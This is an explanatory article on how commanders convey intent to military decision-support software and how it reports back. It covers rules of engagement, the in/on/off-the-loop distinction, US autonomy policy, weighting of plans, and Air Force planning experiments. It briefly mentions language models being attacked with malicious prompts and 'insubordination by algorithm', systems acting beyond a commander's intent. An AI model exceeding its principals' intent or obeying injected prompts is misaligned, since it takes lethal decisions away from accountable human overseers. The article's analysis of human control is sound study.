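# Human-machine teaming in military decisions: how people tell machines what they want and how machines report back

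## What commanders and machines have to tell each other

In human-machine teaming, people and software each do part of a shared task. Over the past decade, this teaming has moved into military headquarters, where software now ranks targets, drafts plans and recommends actions. For it to work, commanders must put what they want into a form the software can use, and the software must present its output in a form they can act on.

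The US military has more than 300 AI projects under way. Congressional auditors examined ten of them in 2026, including tools that identify targets, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The usual reason for such tools is that operational data arrives faster and in greater quantity than people can absorb, as Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle write in a 2024 UK government note. They expect machines to do better at analysing complicated problems and people to do better under uncertainty, where experience and intuition count.

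### One decision, from intent to orders

Suppose a brigade of several thousand soldiers must secure a river crossing. Its commander first issues a commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. It might be one sentence, such as "Hold a crossing so that the division can pass by Thursday, and leave the town beside it unharmed." A captain who finds the planned ford flooded can then look for another without asking, because he knows what the ford was for. The statement can be this short because he and the commander share years of training and a good deal of common sense. Software has only as much of that background as someone has supplied.

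The brigade also works under rules of engagement, the directives that set out when, where and against whom its soldiers may use force. Some of these rules are easy to encode, such as a ban on artillery fire within 500 metres of a hospital, which can be drawn as a circle on a map. A rule that permits fire at anyone who shows hostile intent is much harder to encode, because somebody has to judge what a man running towards a checkpoint intends.

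Next the staff draft courses of action (COAs), which are candidate plans for reaching the commander's goal. They normally prepare more than one, such as a direct assault on the crossing and a quieter crossing upstream. They play each plan through against the enemy's likely responses, then compare the predicted results, often in a table that scores each plan on several criteria and weights each criterion by how much it matters to the commander. Suppose that, on a scale of 1 to 5, the assault scores 5 for speed and 2 for protecting the force, while the upstream crossing scores 3 and 4. If the commander counts speed double, the assault wins 12 to 10. With the same scores, the upstream crossing wins 11 to 9 if protection counts double instead.

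The commander picks or amends a plan, and the staff turn it into orders. Units carry them out and report back, and the cycle starts again. The US Army calls the planning part of this cycle the military decision-making process and teaches it as seven steps, from receiving the mission to producing the orders.

Software can enter the decision cycle at nearly every point. Most of it is decision support systems, which inform or recommend a decision that a person is meant to make. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal program of record in March 2026. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, describes Maven as an intelligence and targeting tool that gives users a common picture of the enemy but does not plan missions or keep aircraft out of each other's way. Ukraine's Delta covers more of the cycle. Volunteers began it in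 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in Donbas, and it now also keeps drones out of each other's way, helps tell friend from foe and applies AI to live video. Planning tools go further and draft courses of action. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists planning support among current American uses and adds that the Pentagon's strategy documents leave responsibility for decisions with military leaders.

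Early in the cycle, somebody has to translate the intent and the rules into a specification. This puts what a person wants into a form a machine can act on, such as a constraint, a weight or a structured order (a message with fixed fields). The choice of form affects which plans the software recommends. "Leave the town unharmed" could become a no-fire zone around the town, a ceiling on estimated civilian casualties, or a penalty that lowers a plan's score as the estimate rises. With the no-fire zone, the software may still recommend shelling a pumping station outside it, which would cut off the town's water. The ceiling makes every plan below it equally acceptable, and with the penalty, a fast enough plan can still score well despite the harm. A human subordinate would probably see that the commander wanted none of these results.

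The software translates its results back into a ranked list for the commander. Scores of 0.81 and 0.74 show which option ranks higher, but not which reports the ranking rests on, how old they are or what would reverse it. This information is hard to supply because, according to the UK government note, the internal steps of a deep neural network are difficult to interpret even for the people who built it, and access to its code may not be enough to predict its output. The note also warns about missing data. An experienced officer may suspect that the enemy has hidden something and form an idea of what it is, which is less straightforward for a machine. Once the commander has chosen, the plan has to be translated again because the orders go to both people and other software.

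### What the person has to grasp

Researchers use the term "situational awareness" for what a decision-maker needs to know. In 1995, Mica Endsley, an engineer who later served as chief scientist of the US Air Force, divided it into three levels.

- Perception is noticing what is there: an analyst sees forty trucks on a road north of the river.
- Comprehension is understanding what it means: she recognises bridging equipment on the trucks and concludes that the enemy intends to cross.
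- Projection is working out what comes next: she estimates that the bridge will be up by dawn, with the brigade's left flank open to attack.

A tool can improve the first level of situational awareness without improving the other two. Software that flags every vehicle in a drone feed would have shown the analyst her forty trucks, but it might also have made the bridging equipment hard to spot among four hundred other vehicles. A team also needs shared situational awareness, which means that its members correctly understand the parts of the situation they all need to know.

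A person who has the software's answer must still decide how far to rely on it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence should have overruled it. A targeting officer shows this bias if he approves a strike on a building because the software labels it a command post, even though the video on his other screen shows families going in and out. The opposite mistake is to ignore a system that is right, which loses the benefit of having it. The aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong. A logistics officer has calibrated trust if she accepts the software's travel times for surveyed highways but sends a scout car up a mountain track for which the software has no data.

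### In, on and off the loop

Discussions of human control usually focus on where the person stands in relation to the "loop", the repeating cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to approve or veto each significant action, as when an officer must confirm every target before a battery fires. A human on the loop watches the system act and steps in if necessary. For example, a ship's defensive gun may engage incoming missiles unless the crew stops it. With a human off the loop, nobody supervises the action as it happens, as when a munition keeps searching for targets after losing its radio link. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University add a human "near the loop", whose role in a limited set of machine tasks changes with circumstances.

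Labels such as "in the loop" are less precise than they seem. Annett and Giordano find no clear standard for how much involvement a human overseer needs to be adequately informed. They also object that approval of the final strike comes too late to count as control, because algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving the person few options. In the river example, a commander could be in the loop when choosing a plan and never learn that the software had discarded a third one.

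American doctrine is moving along this scale. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carried Bloomberg's account of the text. The document describes current practice as human in the loop, with a person initiating actions, and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which amounts to human on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible because the passage comes from a new chapter on the future of targeting, while the official was talking about the present.

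### What US policy requires

The governing American document is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and the current text (Department of Defense, 2023) took effect on 25 January 2023. Its best-known requirement is for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", in the wording of the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* (2023). *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that commanders and operators must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement.

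The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). It sets requirements for autonomous weapons, but what counts as "appropriate" judgement depends on the case. The directive does not specify when a person must exercise that judgement, on what information or with how much time to think. Annett and Giordano also complain in their Breaking Defense essay that it establishes the need for human involvement without a doctrine for achieving it. The 2012 version at least gave a test for failure. It defined an "unintended engagement" partly as collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent would allow, in a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists.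 Anyone who applies that test to a machine needs to know what the commander intended.

Much of the software in a headquarters may fall outside the directive, which defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Bondar and Mande argue in the CSIS paper that officials take this to mean drones and munitions, although the words fit any software that picks targets and directs weapons at them. They want the definition to name such software, but their proposed wording keeps the phrase "without further intervention". A system that recommends a target and waits for an officer to agree would therefore seem to stay outside the definition, although they also claim a wider reach for the change. A 2021 Pentagon memo applies to these systems and sets out six tenets of responsible AI, including real-time monitoring,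 but it lacks the force of a department instruction. KJZZ reported that, of the ten project officials the congressional auditors surveyed, four said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

The directive is due for revision. Its January 2023 update was still the latest as of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. A veteran of Pentagon policy debates told Breaking Defense that 90 days would be enough for modest changes but hardly for a sweeping rewrite. The memorandum also calls for military AI to be steerable, so that people can shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives,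 and controllable, so that they can monitor its operation and outcomes and correct it. These properties correspond roughly to the two translations in the headquarters, and the memorandum leaves the method for both to later guidance. In late July, with the update still pending, Tan (2026) argued for a limited one in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* and noted how often people confuse the terms for degrees of autonomy. No public report of a new version had appeared by early December 2026, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. It still refers to the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has rebranded as the Department of War (MeriTalk, *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*); recent documents use the new name.

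### Four views

Policy has settled so little that people who work on the problem have proposed different answers. Some would write the commander's intent into the system in advance, as constraints and weights that bound everything it does afterwards. Others would have the machine propose several options and a person choose among them. A third group wants engineers to design person and machine as one team from the start, paying as much attention to what each needs from the other as to what either can do alone. A fourth holds that judgement must stay with people, because nobody can write all of it down beforehand. Many people hold more than one of these views. An officer may want fixed limits around the town and a free choice of plans within them, and still insist on deciding in person about anything nobody foresaw when setting the limits.

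## The first view: write the commander's intent into the system in advance

Annett and Giordano argue in their May 2026 essay for Breaking Defense that approving only the final strike comes too late, but that if a person has to approve every step before it, the headquarters loses the speed for which it bought the software. Suppose the river brigade's planning software makes 600 intermediate choices in an hour, such as which drone to send north and which report to discard. At 30 seconds each, an officer would need five hours to approve them. Annett and Giordano would instead put the commander's wishes into the software before it starts, so that "every automated decision is bounded and guided by human choices".

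*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how people lose influence across five levels of autonomy. Assistive software gathers data and leaves the decision to a person. Advisory software ranks the options, and its ranking frames the problem before anyone starts deliberating. Under supervisory autonomy, the software carries out limited tasks while a person watches, often passively. At the levels above that, the software selects and executes actions itself, and people exercise authority mainly through design and authorisation. On this account, human judgement moves to these earlier stages as autonomy rises, so commanders should apply it there. The evidence is weaker than the argument. Annett and Giordano write that early intelligence and surveillance tools have already narrowed the options people see, but they name no case.

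Speed strengthens the argument for specifying intent in advance. In *The Evolution of the Loop* (2026), a US Army blog post, Annett and Giordano call the shrinking interval between sensing and action "cognitive compression". Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, expects commander's intent to become decisive if AI pushes war beyond the speed of human thought. Jamming also strengthens the argument, and the Modern War Institute's *The Commander's Path to Victory* recommends that units rely on a shared grasp of the commander's intent to coordinate when their radios fail. Once a drone loses its link, its commander can control it only through the instructions it already carries, so even people who distrust advance specification need some of it here.

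Armies already command people in this way. American doctrine calls the practice mission command. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* quotes the Army's description of it as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution". *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Helmuth von Moltke, the 19th-century Prussian field marshal whose army had outgrown its communications. Moltke selected and trained officers so carefully that they could predict one another's actions without exchanging messages.

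A short statement of intent depends on more than shared training to work. McDowell and colleagues suggest that staffs still repeat orders, rephrase them and discuss them in groups because doing so builds common understanding, and they warn that new technology often replaces these habits. Software needs a substitute for both the training and the discussion.

### Orders, plays and plain language

One long-standing approach is to write orders in a formal language. Around 2000, US Army researchers began work on Battle Management Language (BML), which covers both orders and reports. Staffs in training exercises wrote orders as free text, and operators then retyped them for the simulation. The researchers wanted a single version of each order that both people and simulations could read, built around who, what, when, where and why.

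Ulrich Schade and Michael Hieb supplied a formal grammar in *Development of Formal Grammars to Support Coalition Command and Control* (2006). Each order opens with a verb, which determines the fields that follow: who gives the task, who carries it out, whom or what it affects, where, when and why. A label lets other orders refer to it. For the river brigade, a simplified order in this style might be:

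> seize; from 1st Brigade; to 2nd Battalion; enemy guard company; at the mill bridge; start by 0500 Thursday; in order to enable task 12; label task 11

Software can reject this order if the start time is missing. If task 12 is the division's river crossing and the division cancels it, the software can also flag that task 11 no longer has a purpose.

Hieb and Schade extended the grammar to the commander's intent in *Formalizing Command Intent Through Development of a Command and Control Grammar* (2007), dividing it into a purpose, key tasks and an end state. This works well for "hold a crossing", since a machine can check whether friendly troops hold one. "Leave the town unharmed" can also be written into the end state, but the grammar does not determine whether cutting off the town's water counts as harm.

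The C2SIM standard, which the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization approved in 2020, combines BML's orders and reports with an earlier format for setting up scenarios. Headquarters software, simulations and robots from different countries can use it to exchange messages with agreed terms. Two systems that follow C2SIM will identify the same bridge and deadline from an order to seize it, but somebody still has to specify how many casualties the sender would accept.

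*Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), by Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, takes its model from sport. A quarterback calls a play by name, and his teammates know their parts because they have practised it. A commander could likewise call "screen the crossing" and leave the software to assign drones, routes and timings from a stored template. She could also tell it to use three drones, start at 0400 and stay two kilometres from the town.

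In Miller and Parasuraman's scheme, the person decides each time how much to delegate (hand decisions to a machine without reviewing each result). The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) calls automation "adaptable" when a person can change its level during operation and "adaptive" when it changes its own level. Plays are adaptable and quick to call, but they cover only situations that somebody prepared for. If the enemy has placed air defences in the woods since the staff wrote "screen the crossing", the template will still send drones over the woods unless the commander notices and adds a restriction.

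Language models may remove the need for a special vocabulary. Strachan reports in *Team Players* that the US Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, has offered a $100 million prize for an "orchestrator" that turns speech, text or screen input into tasks for several autonomous vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon's autonomous weapons group, wants operators to command in "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". Two narrower systems for underwater vehicles, Word2Wave from the University of Florida and OceanChat from Georgia Tech and Notre Dame, convert written or spoken instructions into structured mission plans.

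The unit's own sample order shows the difficulty: "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure." A model might convert it into four fields:

- action: follow
- target: vessel 14
- distance: 20 km
- avoid: radar coverage

If the vessel's radar reaches 25 kilometres, no drone can satisfy both conditions, and the sentence does not rank them. A human crew would ask which matters more, or work it out from the purpose of the mission. Strachan warns that an enemy could attack language models with malicious prompts, and that the models tend to fill gaps with assumptions. A language model may therefore fill in a missing field and carry on with an order that a grammar would reject.

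Freestone (2026) discusses the same weakness for the Australian Army in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*. He points out that natural language did not evolve to command machines. Even between people, it fails often enough, sometimes catastrophically, that armies supplement it with protocols and training.

McDowell and colleagues, who work on command systems for the US Army, expect staffs to combine these forms. An officer might state an objective in plain words, correct the proposed route and then add a fixed limit, such as "maintain a distance between 800 to 1000 m above mountain terrain". Advance instructions alone would not cover one of their examples, "the enemy has weaponized trees, so avoid trees when possible", because nobody would have written that rule before the operation. Staffs must therefore be able to amend the specification later.

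By July 2026, the Army had not solved the problem of telling machines what commanders want. Amar Marathe, who manages the Army's experimental planning platform COA-GPT, described communicating intent clearly across a distributed team of soldiers and systems as a major scientific hurdle, according to DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. His team lets leaders draw on a shared map. A drawing shows the edge of a no-fire zone better than a sentence can, but it is little help in expressing a priority such as "speed matters more than fuel".

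### Weights and constraints

Whatever form the order takes, the software has to turn "be quick, but be careful of the town" into a way to rank plans. Weights adjust each plan's total score, while a hard constraint removes any plan that breaks it, however well the plan scores otherwise.

Suppose the brigade has two plans for the crossing, each scored out of 10 for speed, force protection and civilian safety. The software multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, plan A gets 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.8.

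| Plan | Speed | Force protection | Civilian safety | Total at weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total at weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 4 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6.2 | 6.5 |

A wins with the first set of weights and B with the second, though the only difference is that a tenth of the total weight has moved from speed to civilian safety. If force protection stays at 0.3, the plans tie when speed has a weight of 0.425 and civilian safety 0.275. A commander who tells her staff that civilians matter "a good deal" could mean a civilian safety weight above or below 0.275, so the officer who enters 0.2 or 0.3 chooses the plan, perhaps without realising it.

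The weights determine how much of a gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another. One extra point of speed makes up for a loss of two and a half points of civilian safety under the first set of weights, and one and a third points under the second. B's lead under the second set is therefore fragile. If engineers find a faster way to lay the bridge and A's speed score rises to 10, its total rises to 6.7 and it overtakes B, even though the town is in as much danger as before.

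A floor of 5 on civilian safety rules out plan A, which scores 4, whatever the weights and however fast the plan is. The floor is also useful when every plan falls below it, because the software then recommends nothing and the problem returns to the commander. A weighted sum always produces a highest score, even when all the plans are terrible.

Floors also have defects, especially when the scores are estimates. If an analyst revises A's civilian safety from 4 to 5, A meets the floor and, with the first set of weights, wins by 7.0 to 6.2. If the staff can estimate civilian safety only to within a point, the choice between A and B depends on a difference they cannot measure. B also gets no credit under the floor for scoring 8 when 5 is enough. A commander who wants more than the minimum for the town needs to give civilian safety a weight as well as a floor.

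The weights and the floor both depend on the scale used for the scores. Suppose a contractor measures civilian safety out of 5 instead of 10, so that A gets 2 and B gets 4, and nobody adjusts anything else. With the second set of weights, A now wins by 5.7 to 5.3, and the old floor of 5 would exclude both plans. A commander who approves the weights without seeing the scales therefore doesn't know how much civilian safety will count in the decision.

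A commander's obligation not to attack hospitals that are not being used for military purposes works better as a constraint than as a weight, because no gain in speed makes such an attack lawful. The law of war's rule of proportionality is harder to express in either form. It forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. A fixed ceiling on casualties leaves out the advantage, and a fixed weight applies the same trade-off between lives and advantage in every case.

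### Synthesized Command and Control

Annett and Giordano's proposal, Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm), uses constraints and weights that vary with circumstances. Their Breaking Defense essay describes authority under SYNTHComm as "a continuously engineered property of the system", whereas older models locate it in separate decisions by people. Annett (2026) gives the institutional reason in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, arguing that legal and policy limits work better when built into a model's objectives, interface and escalation thresholds, and into the staff's workflow, than when applied through occasional outside reviews.

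The mathematics of SYNTHComm comes from signal processing. Music mixes slow vibrations (bass) with fast ones (treble), and an equaliser turns each band up or down. SYNTHComm describes a system's behaviour in the same way, as a function of frequency f:

- A(f) is the system's activity. Its slow components, which seldom change, include the commander's intent, policy limits and long-term objectives. Its fast components are reactions to local conditions, surprises and opportunities.
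- W(f) is a weighting function that sets how strongly each component may show in the system's behaviour, given the mission's priorities, the acceptable risk and the conditions of the moment.
- S(f) is the behaviour that results when W is applied to A. If W works like an ordinary filter, S(f) = W(f) × A(f).

On the night of the crossing, the slow part of a drone's behaviour might be to watch the bridge and stay out of the town. The fast part might be to swerve around a rain squall or follow a truck that has just appeared. W could stay at 1 for the slow part, which leaves it intact. For the fast part, W might be 0.9 over open fields and 0.2 near the houses, where the drone would mostly keep to its plan and let the truck go. The weighting changes automatically as the drone moves. The designers hope this lets the commander's priorities shape every movement without a pause for approval.

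Annett and Giordano are extending the model with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A drone 800 metres from the town might count as "near" it to a degree of 0.7, and its identification of a target might count as "doubtful" to a degree of 0.5. A common method applies the rule "if near the town and doubtful of the target, defer to the supervisor" to the lower of the two degrees, 0.5. Authority can then shift gradually between person and machine. This makes sense for controlling a drone's speed or its distance from a road, but a missile is either fired or not, so somebody has to choose the value at which the system asks a person instead of going ahead.

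Frequency is also a doubtful guide to what a commander would want. A filter that damps fast reactions near a town could damp the decision to call off a strike because children have run into the street. It would also preserve a slow, steady mistake, such as watching the wrong house for a week. Annett and Giordano allow W to strengthen or weaken fast behaviour according to context, but then the result depends mostly on whatever recognises the context, and the split into slow and fast adds little.

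The notation is not yet settled either. The essay's text defines S(f) as the system's realised behaviour, but the diagram's caption defines it as "supervisory constraints", which would make it an input. The essay also doesn't explain how a decision such as "cross at the mill" becomes an amplitude at some frequency. At this stage, SYNTHComm is more useful as a picture of how control might be spread across a system than as a set of equations for building one.

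### Who sets the weighting, and how anyone would check it

Annett and Giordano divide the work of specifying what a system should do among several people. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) describes an earlier version of their model, in which system architects encode the basic logic, commanders define the mission's parameters and ethical boundaries, and field supervisors can override or halt the system. *A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military Contexts* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) applies this division to the Army's military decision-making process, assigning complementary roles to commanders, staffs and software at each stage of planning.

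Dividing the roles does not settle who chooses the numbers. The 2025 essay assigns ethical boundaries to commanders, but it also says that encoded priorities and weighted assessments come from developers and operational designers, and that commanders put them into effect. A contractor's engineer could, months before the operation, set the weight of speed relative to civilian safety, and the commander would inherit it. Even if she were free in principle to change the number, she might not know that her plan would change at 0.275.

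The essays also leave open how to get the weights from the commander. She could state them, but few people know whether they value civilian safety at 0.2 or 0.3. The staff could instead show her pairs of plans and infer the weights from her choices, much as McDowell and colleagues expect feedback on several plans to teach the software which features people prefer. If she picks A over B, and force protection stays at 0.3, her weight for speed must be above 0.425. This works only if she decides by something like a weighted sum. DARPA's In the Moment programme has tried to measure how people decide hard cases, but critics of the whole approach doubt that people can express all their judgement in any such form.

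Testing is also a problem, because software can follow a specification perfectly when the specification is wrong. Engineers can easily check that the software follows its specification by giving it plans A and B and confirming that the floor removes A. Many of the standards in the 2025 essay concern this sort of performance, such as precise inference, quick response and recovery from faults. The essay also calls for checks that outputs stay within legal and ethical limits, and for an archive of decisions that investigators can audit. To test whether the weights express what the commander meant, engineers would need cases where people agree on what she would have wanted, including cases nobody considered when setting the weights. The essays on SYNTHComm report no trials of whether the software follows its specification or whether the weights match the commander's intent.

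Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, argues that reliability, transparency and past performance are not enough to evaluate probabilistic and often opaque command systems. He would instead ask whether a system fits its operational environment well enough to support sound judgement. For W, that would mean testing the same weights in different surroundings, since a setting that keeps drones suitably cautious near a small town might stop them from acting at all in a large city.

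*The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, where Annett and Giordano work, uses the phrase "insubordination by algorithm" for systems that do something unforeseen and exceed the commander's intent. The phrase suits software that breaks its instructions, but it is misleading in the case of the pumping station outside the no-fire zone, where the software would have followed its instructions exactly.

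Annett and Giordano combine advance specification with later human review. Their 2025 essay requires immediate human evaluation and approval before a system designates or engages a target. They answer the objection that people are slow by arguing that the delay allows more accurate judgment, since only people can assess proportionality and collateral risk. *Losing the Loop* adds mandatory human checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds. In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026), the commander sits above the decision cycle and sets the intent, parameters and engagement criteria, while the machines sense, sort and execute. A person still decides whether to use force. Murray and colleagues accept that a machine could decide faster, but they don't think the added speed justifies the loss of accountability.

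These safeguards are hard to reconcile with the May essay, which denies that human approval of lethal force solves the control problem and warns against halting an automated process to ask for input. The most plausible way to reconcile them is to treat final approval as necessary but insufficient. The weighting would govern the hundreds of earlier choices, and a person would still decide on the strike. That position is easier to defend than advance specification alone, but it gives up some of the promised speed.

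It also leaves a conflict between urgency and risk. Annett and Giordano want deeper human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. Both conditions hold when a missile launcher stops for three minutes beside a school, and their essays contain no rule for which should prevail.

Their complaint about narrowed options also applies to their own remedy. If the commander set a floor of 5 on civilian safety last month, the software will remove plan A before she sees it. She chose that floor herself, whereas she would not have chosen the software's own ranking, but she set it without knowing about this river or this town. She may want to know that A missed the floor by a single point and would have got the division across a day earlier. Unless the software reports what it removed, she will see only plan B at her checkpoint.

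## The second view: the machine proposes and the human chooses

A commander who sees only plan B at her checkpoint has little left to decide. Under the second view, the software would show her plans A and B side by side, along with others her staff had no time to draft. She would choose by comparing what each plan would gain and lose at this river, without having to decide in advance how much civilian safety she would give up for speed.

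Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the US Air Force team running the Advanced Battle Management System, a programme to connect the service's sensors, weapons and headquarters, argues for this approach in an Air Force release carried by DVIDS. He gives the example of a bomber that could approach its target along several routes, each with its own risks and its own need for tankers, surveillance or attacks on air defences. He argues that software can explore many such plans, and that commanders can carry out a few and keep the others open as the situation develops.

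Four routes, five weapons, three tankers and four departure times make 240 possible plans, but the human staff in one Air Force test wrote three plans in 16 minutes. People also tend to start with the equipment they know. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger is a battle manager, who directs aircraft and assigns weapons from a control centre. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, he admitted that he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance plane when he needs to investigate something, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger.

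The team also insists that people make the decisions. It wants an AI staff officer that drafts plans, not an AI commander that orders lethal force, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Ohlund, however, describes a much smaller role for people. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he says "human on the loop" means that the computer makes all the recommendations and puts them in order, and the person will "just make some final decisions". By the usual definition, that person is still in the loop because the software waits for approval.

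### From a problem to a ranked list

Ohlund's team has divided command and control into 52 decisions, which it calls the Transformational Model. Three of them together turn a problem into candidate plans, as Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, explains. One problem in a 2025 test was to protect a disabled Navy ship adrift at sea, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Suppose that a tug will reach such a ship at noon and that enemy boats may attack it before then. The process might run like this:

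1. Staff enter the problem, the data on aircraft, weapons and fuel, and the commander's intent, such as "Keep the ship safe until the tug arrives, and do not fire first."
2. The software lists the actions that are possible, permissible and desirable. It might include finding the boats, warning them off and jamming their radios, but not striking them first.
3. For each action, it ranks the "effectors", meaning the weapons, sensors or other equipment that could carry it out. For finding the boats, it might put a satellite first and a patrol aircraft second.
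4. It adds the support that each choice needs, such as a tanker or a data link, which turns the choice into a course of action.
5. It checks each plan against fuel, time, routes and available forces, and drops the plans that fail.
6. It ranks the rest against the intent and displays them. A person picks one, edits it or rejects them all.

A fuel calculation shows how the fifth step works. Suppose the fighters can stay airborne for three hours, the ship is 50 minutes away, and they must land with 20 minutes of fuel left. Flying there and back takes 100 minutes, so they can spend 60 minutes over the ship. A pair that takes off at 0600 arrives at 0650 and has to leave at 0750, more than four hours before the tug comes. The software should therefore reject a plan with one pair of fighters and no tanker, but it could pass a plan with a tanker or with six pairs in succession.

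Army staffs make similar checks by hand. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (Kase, Hung and colleagues, 2022) describes how they screen each plan against the time, space and resources available. The whole planning process can take days or weeks, so the Army has also looked to software.

COA-GPT, which Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2024, was an early attempt to generate plans with a language model. A commander described the mission in text and images. The model, which had military doctrine in its prompt, drafted plans within seconds, and the commander could ask for changes in plain words before approving one. Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a version of the computer game StarCraft II adapted for military scenarios. COA-GPT scored higher than AI agents that had learned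 the game by trial and error, but it lost more friendly forces, so a commander who put force protection first might have preferred those agents.

Goecks and Waytowich ran COA-GPT on versions of GPT-4, which is several generations behind current models, and tested it in a computer game, which leaves out most of what makes planning hard. Since then, the Air Force has tested the same idea with several competing systems and with serving battle managers as users.

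### What a comparison has to show

The sixth step needs more than a score for each plan. Suppose the boats are equally likely to attack the drifting ship from the north or the south. If the fighters guard the north, the ship has a 90% chance of surviving an attack from the north and a 60% chance of surviving one from the south, which averages 75%. Guarding the south also averages 75%. Splitting the fighters gives the ship an 80% chance either way, so the split patrol ranks first.

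A satellite will pass over at 0800, however, and show which side the boats are on. If the fighters wait for it, the commander can send them to the correct side and raise the ship's chances to 90%. Software that scores only fixed plans would miss this option. The commander also needs to see what the 90% depends on, because fighters that leave at 0800 do not arrive until 0850. A useful display might compare the two plans like this:

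| | Split patrol | Wait for the satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the ship survives | 80% | 90% |
| Main assumption | An attack is equally likely from either side | The boats cannot attack before 0850 |
| Supporting assets | A tanker from 0600 | A satellite, then a tanker from 0800 |
| Main risk | Too few fighters on the side attacked | Cloud hides the boats |
| Still open at 0700 | Little, because the tanker has left | Guarding either side, splitting the fighters or using the tanker elsewhere |

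A commander who thinks the boats could arrive by 0830 would now choose the split patrol, despite its lower score. She could also edit the second plan by sending one pair of fighters early. If the display showed only 80% and 90%, she would not think of the assumption or the edit.

Planners have asked for similar information. Dominguez, McDermott and Brown (2020), in *Human Machine Teaming Elements of AI-enabled Course of Action Wargaming*, interviewed six instructors from Army leadership schools for a project on planning software. The needs they identified included seeing how the enemy could react over time and how likely each enemy plan was, so that staff would know how long to spend preparing for it. They had not yet tested whether showing this information would lead to better choices.

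Kase and colleagues would give the commander a short list of the best and near-best plans, drawn as a tree of choices and linked to a map. Each branch would show the estimated risks and rewards. The tree could also include decisions that can't be shown on a map, such as deceiving the enemy's computer networks. A short list makes the plans easier to compare, but whoever sets its length also decides which plans are left out.

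Some of the Air Force's tools already gave reasons for their rankings in 2025, and battle managers told DefenseScoop that this made them more confident, though that doesn't show that they made better decisions. Ohlund wanted the next round of software to show risk and the opportunities and material gained or lost, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. The Air Force's release on that round reports how fast and how good the plans were, but not what the software showed operators.

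### The DASH experiments

The Air Force has tested these tools in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). At each two-week event in Las Vegas, companies and a team of military coders write software for part of the planning process, and battle managers try it in a simulated conflict. A larger version in 2026, called MASH, combined the software from several steps. The Air Force has reported these results:

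| Round | Task for the software | Speed | Quantity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | List possible actions | Decisions seven times faster with software | Three times as many valid solutions | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | 30 times as many options | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generate full plans | Under 1 minute, against about 19 for people | No figure | Best system's plans 97% viable, people's 48% |
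| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six taskings in the time of one, by one officer's account | No figure | No figure |
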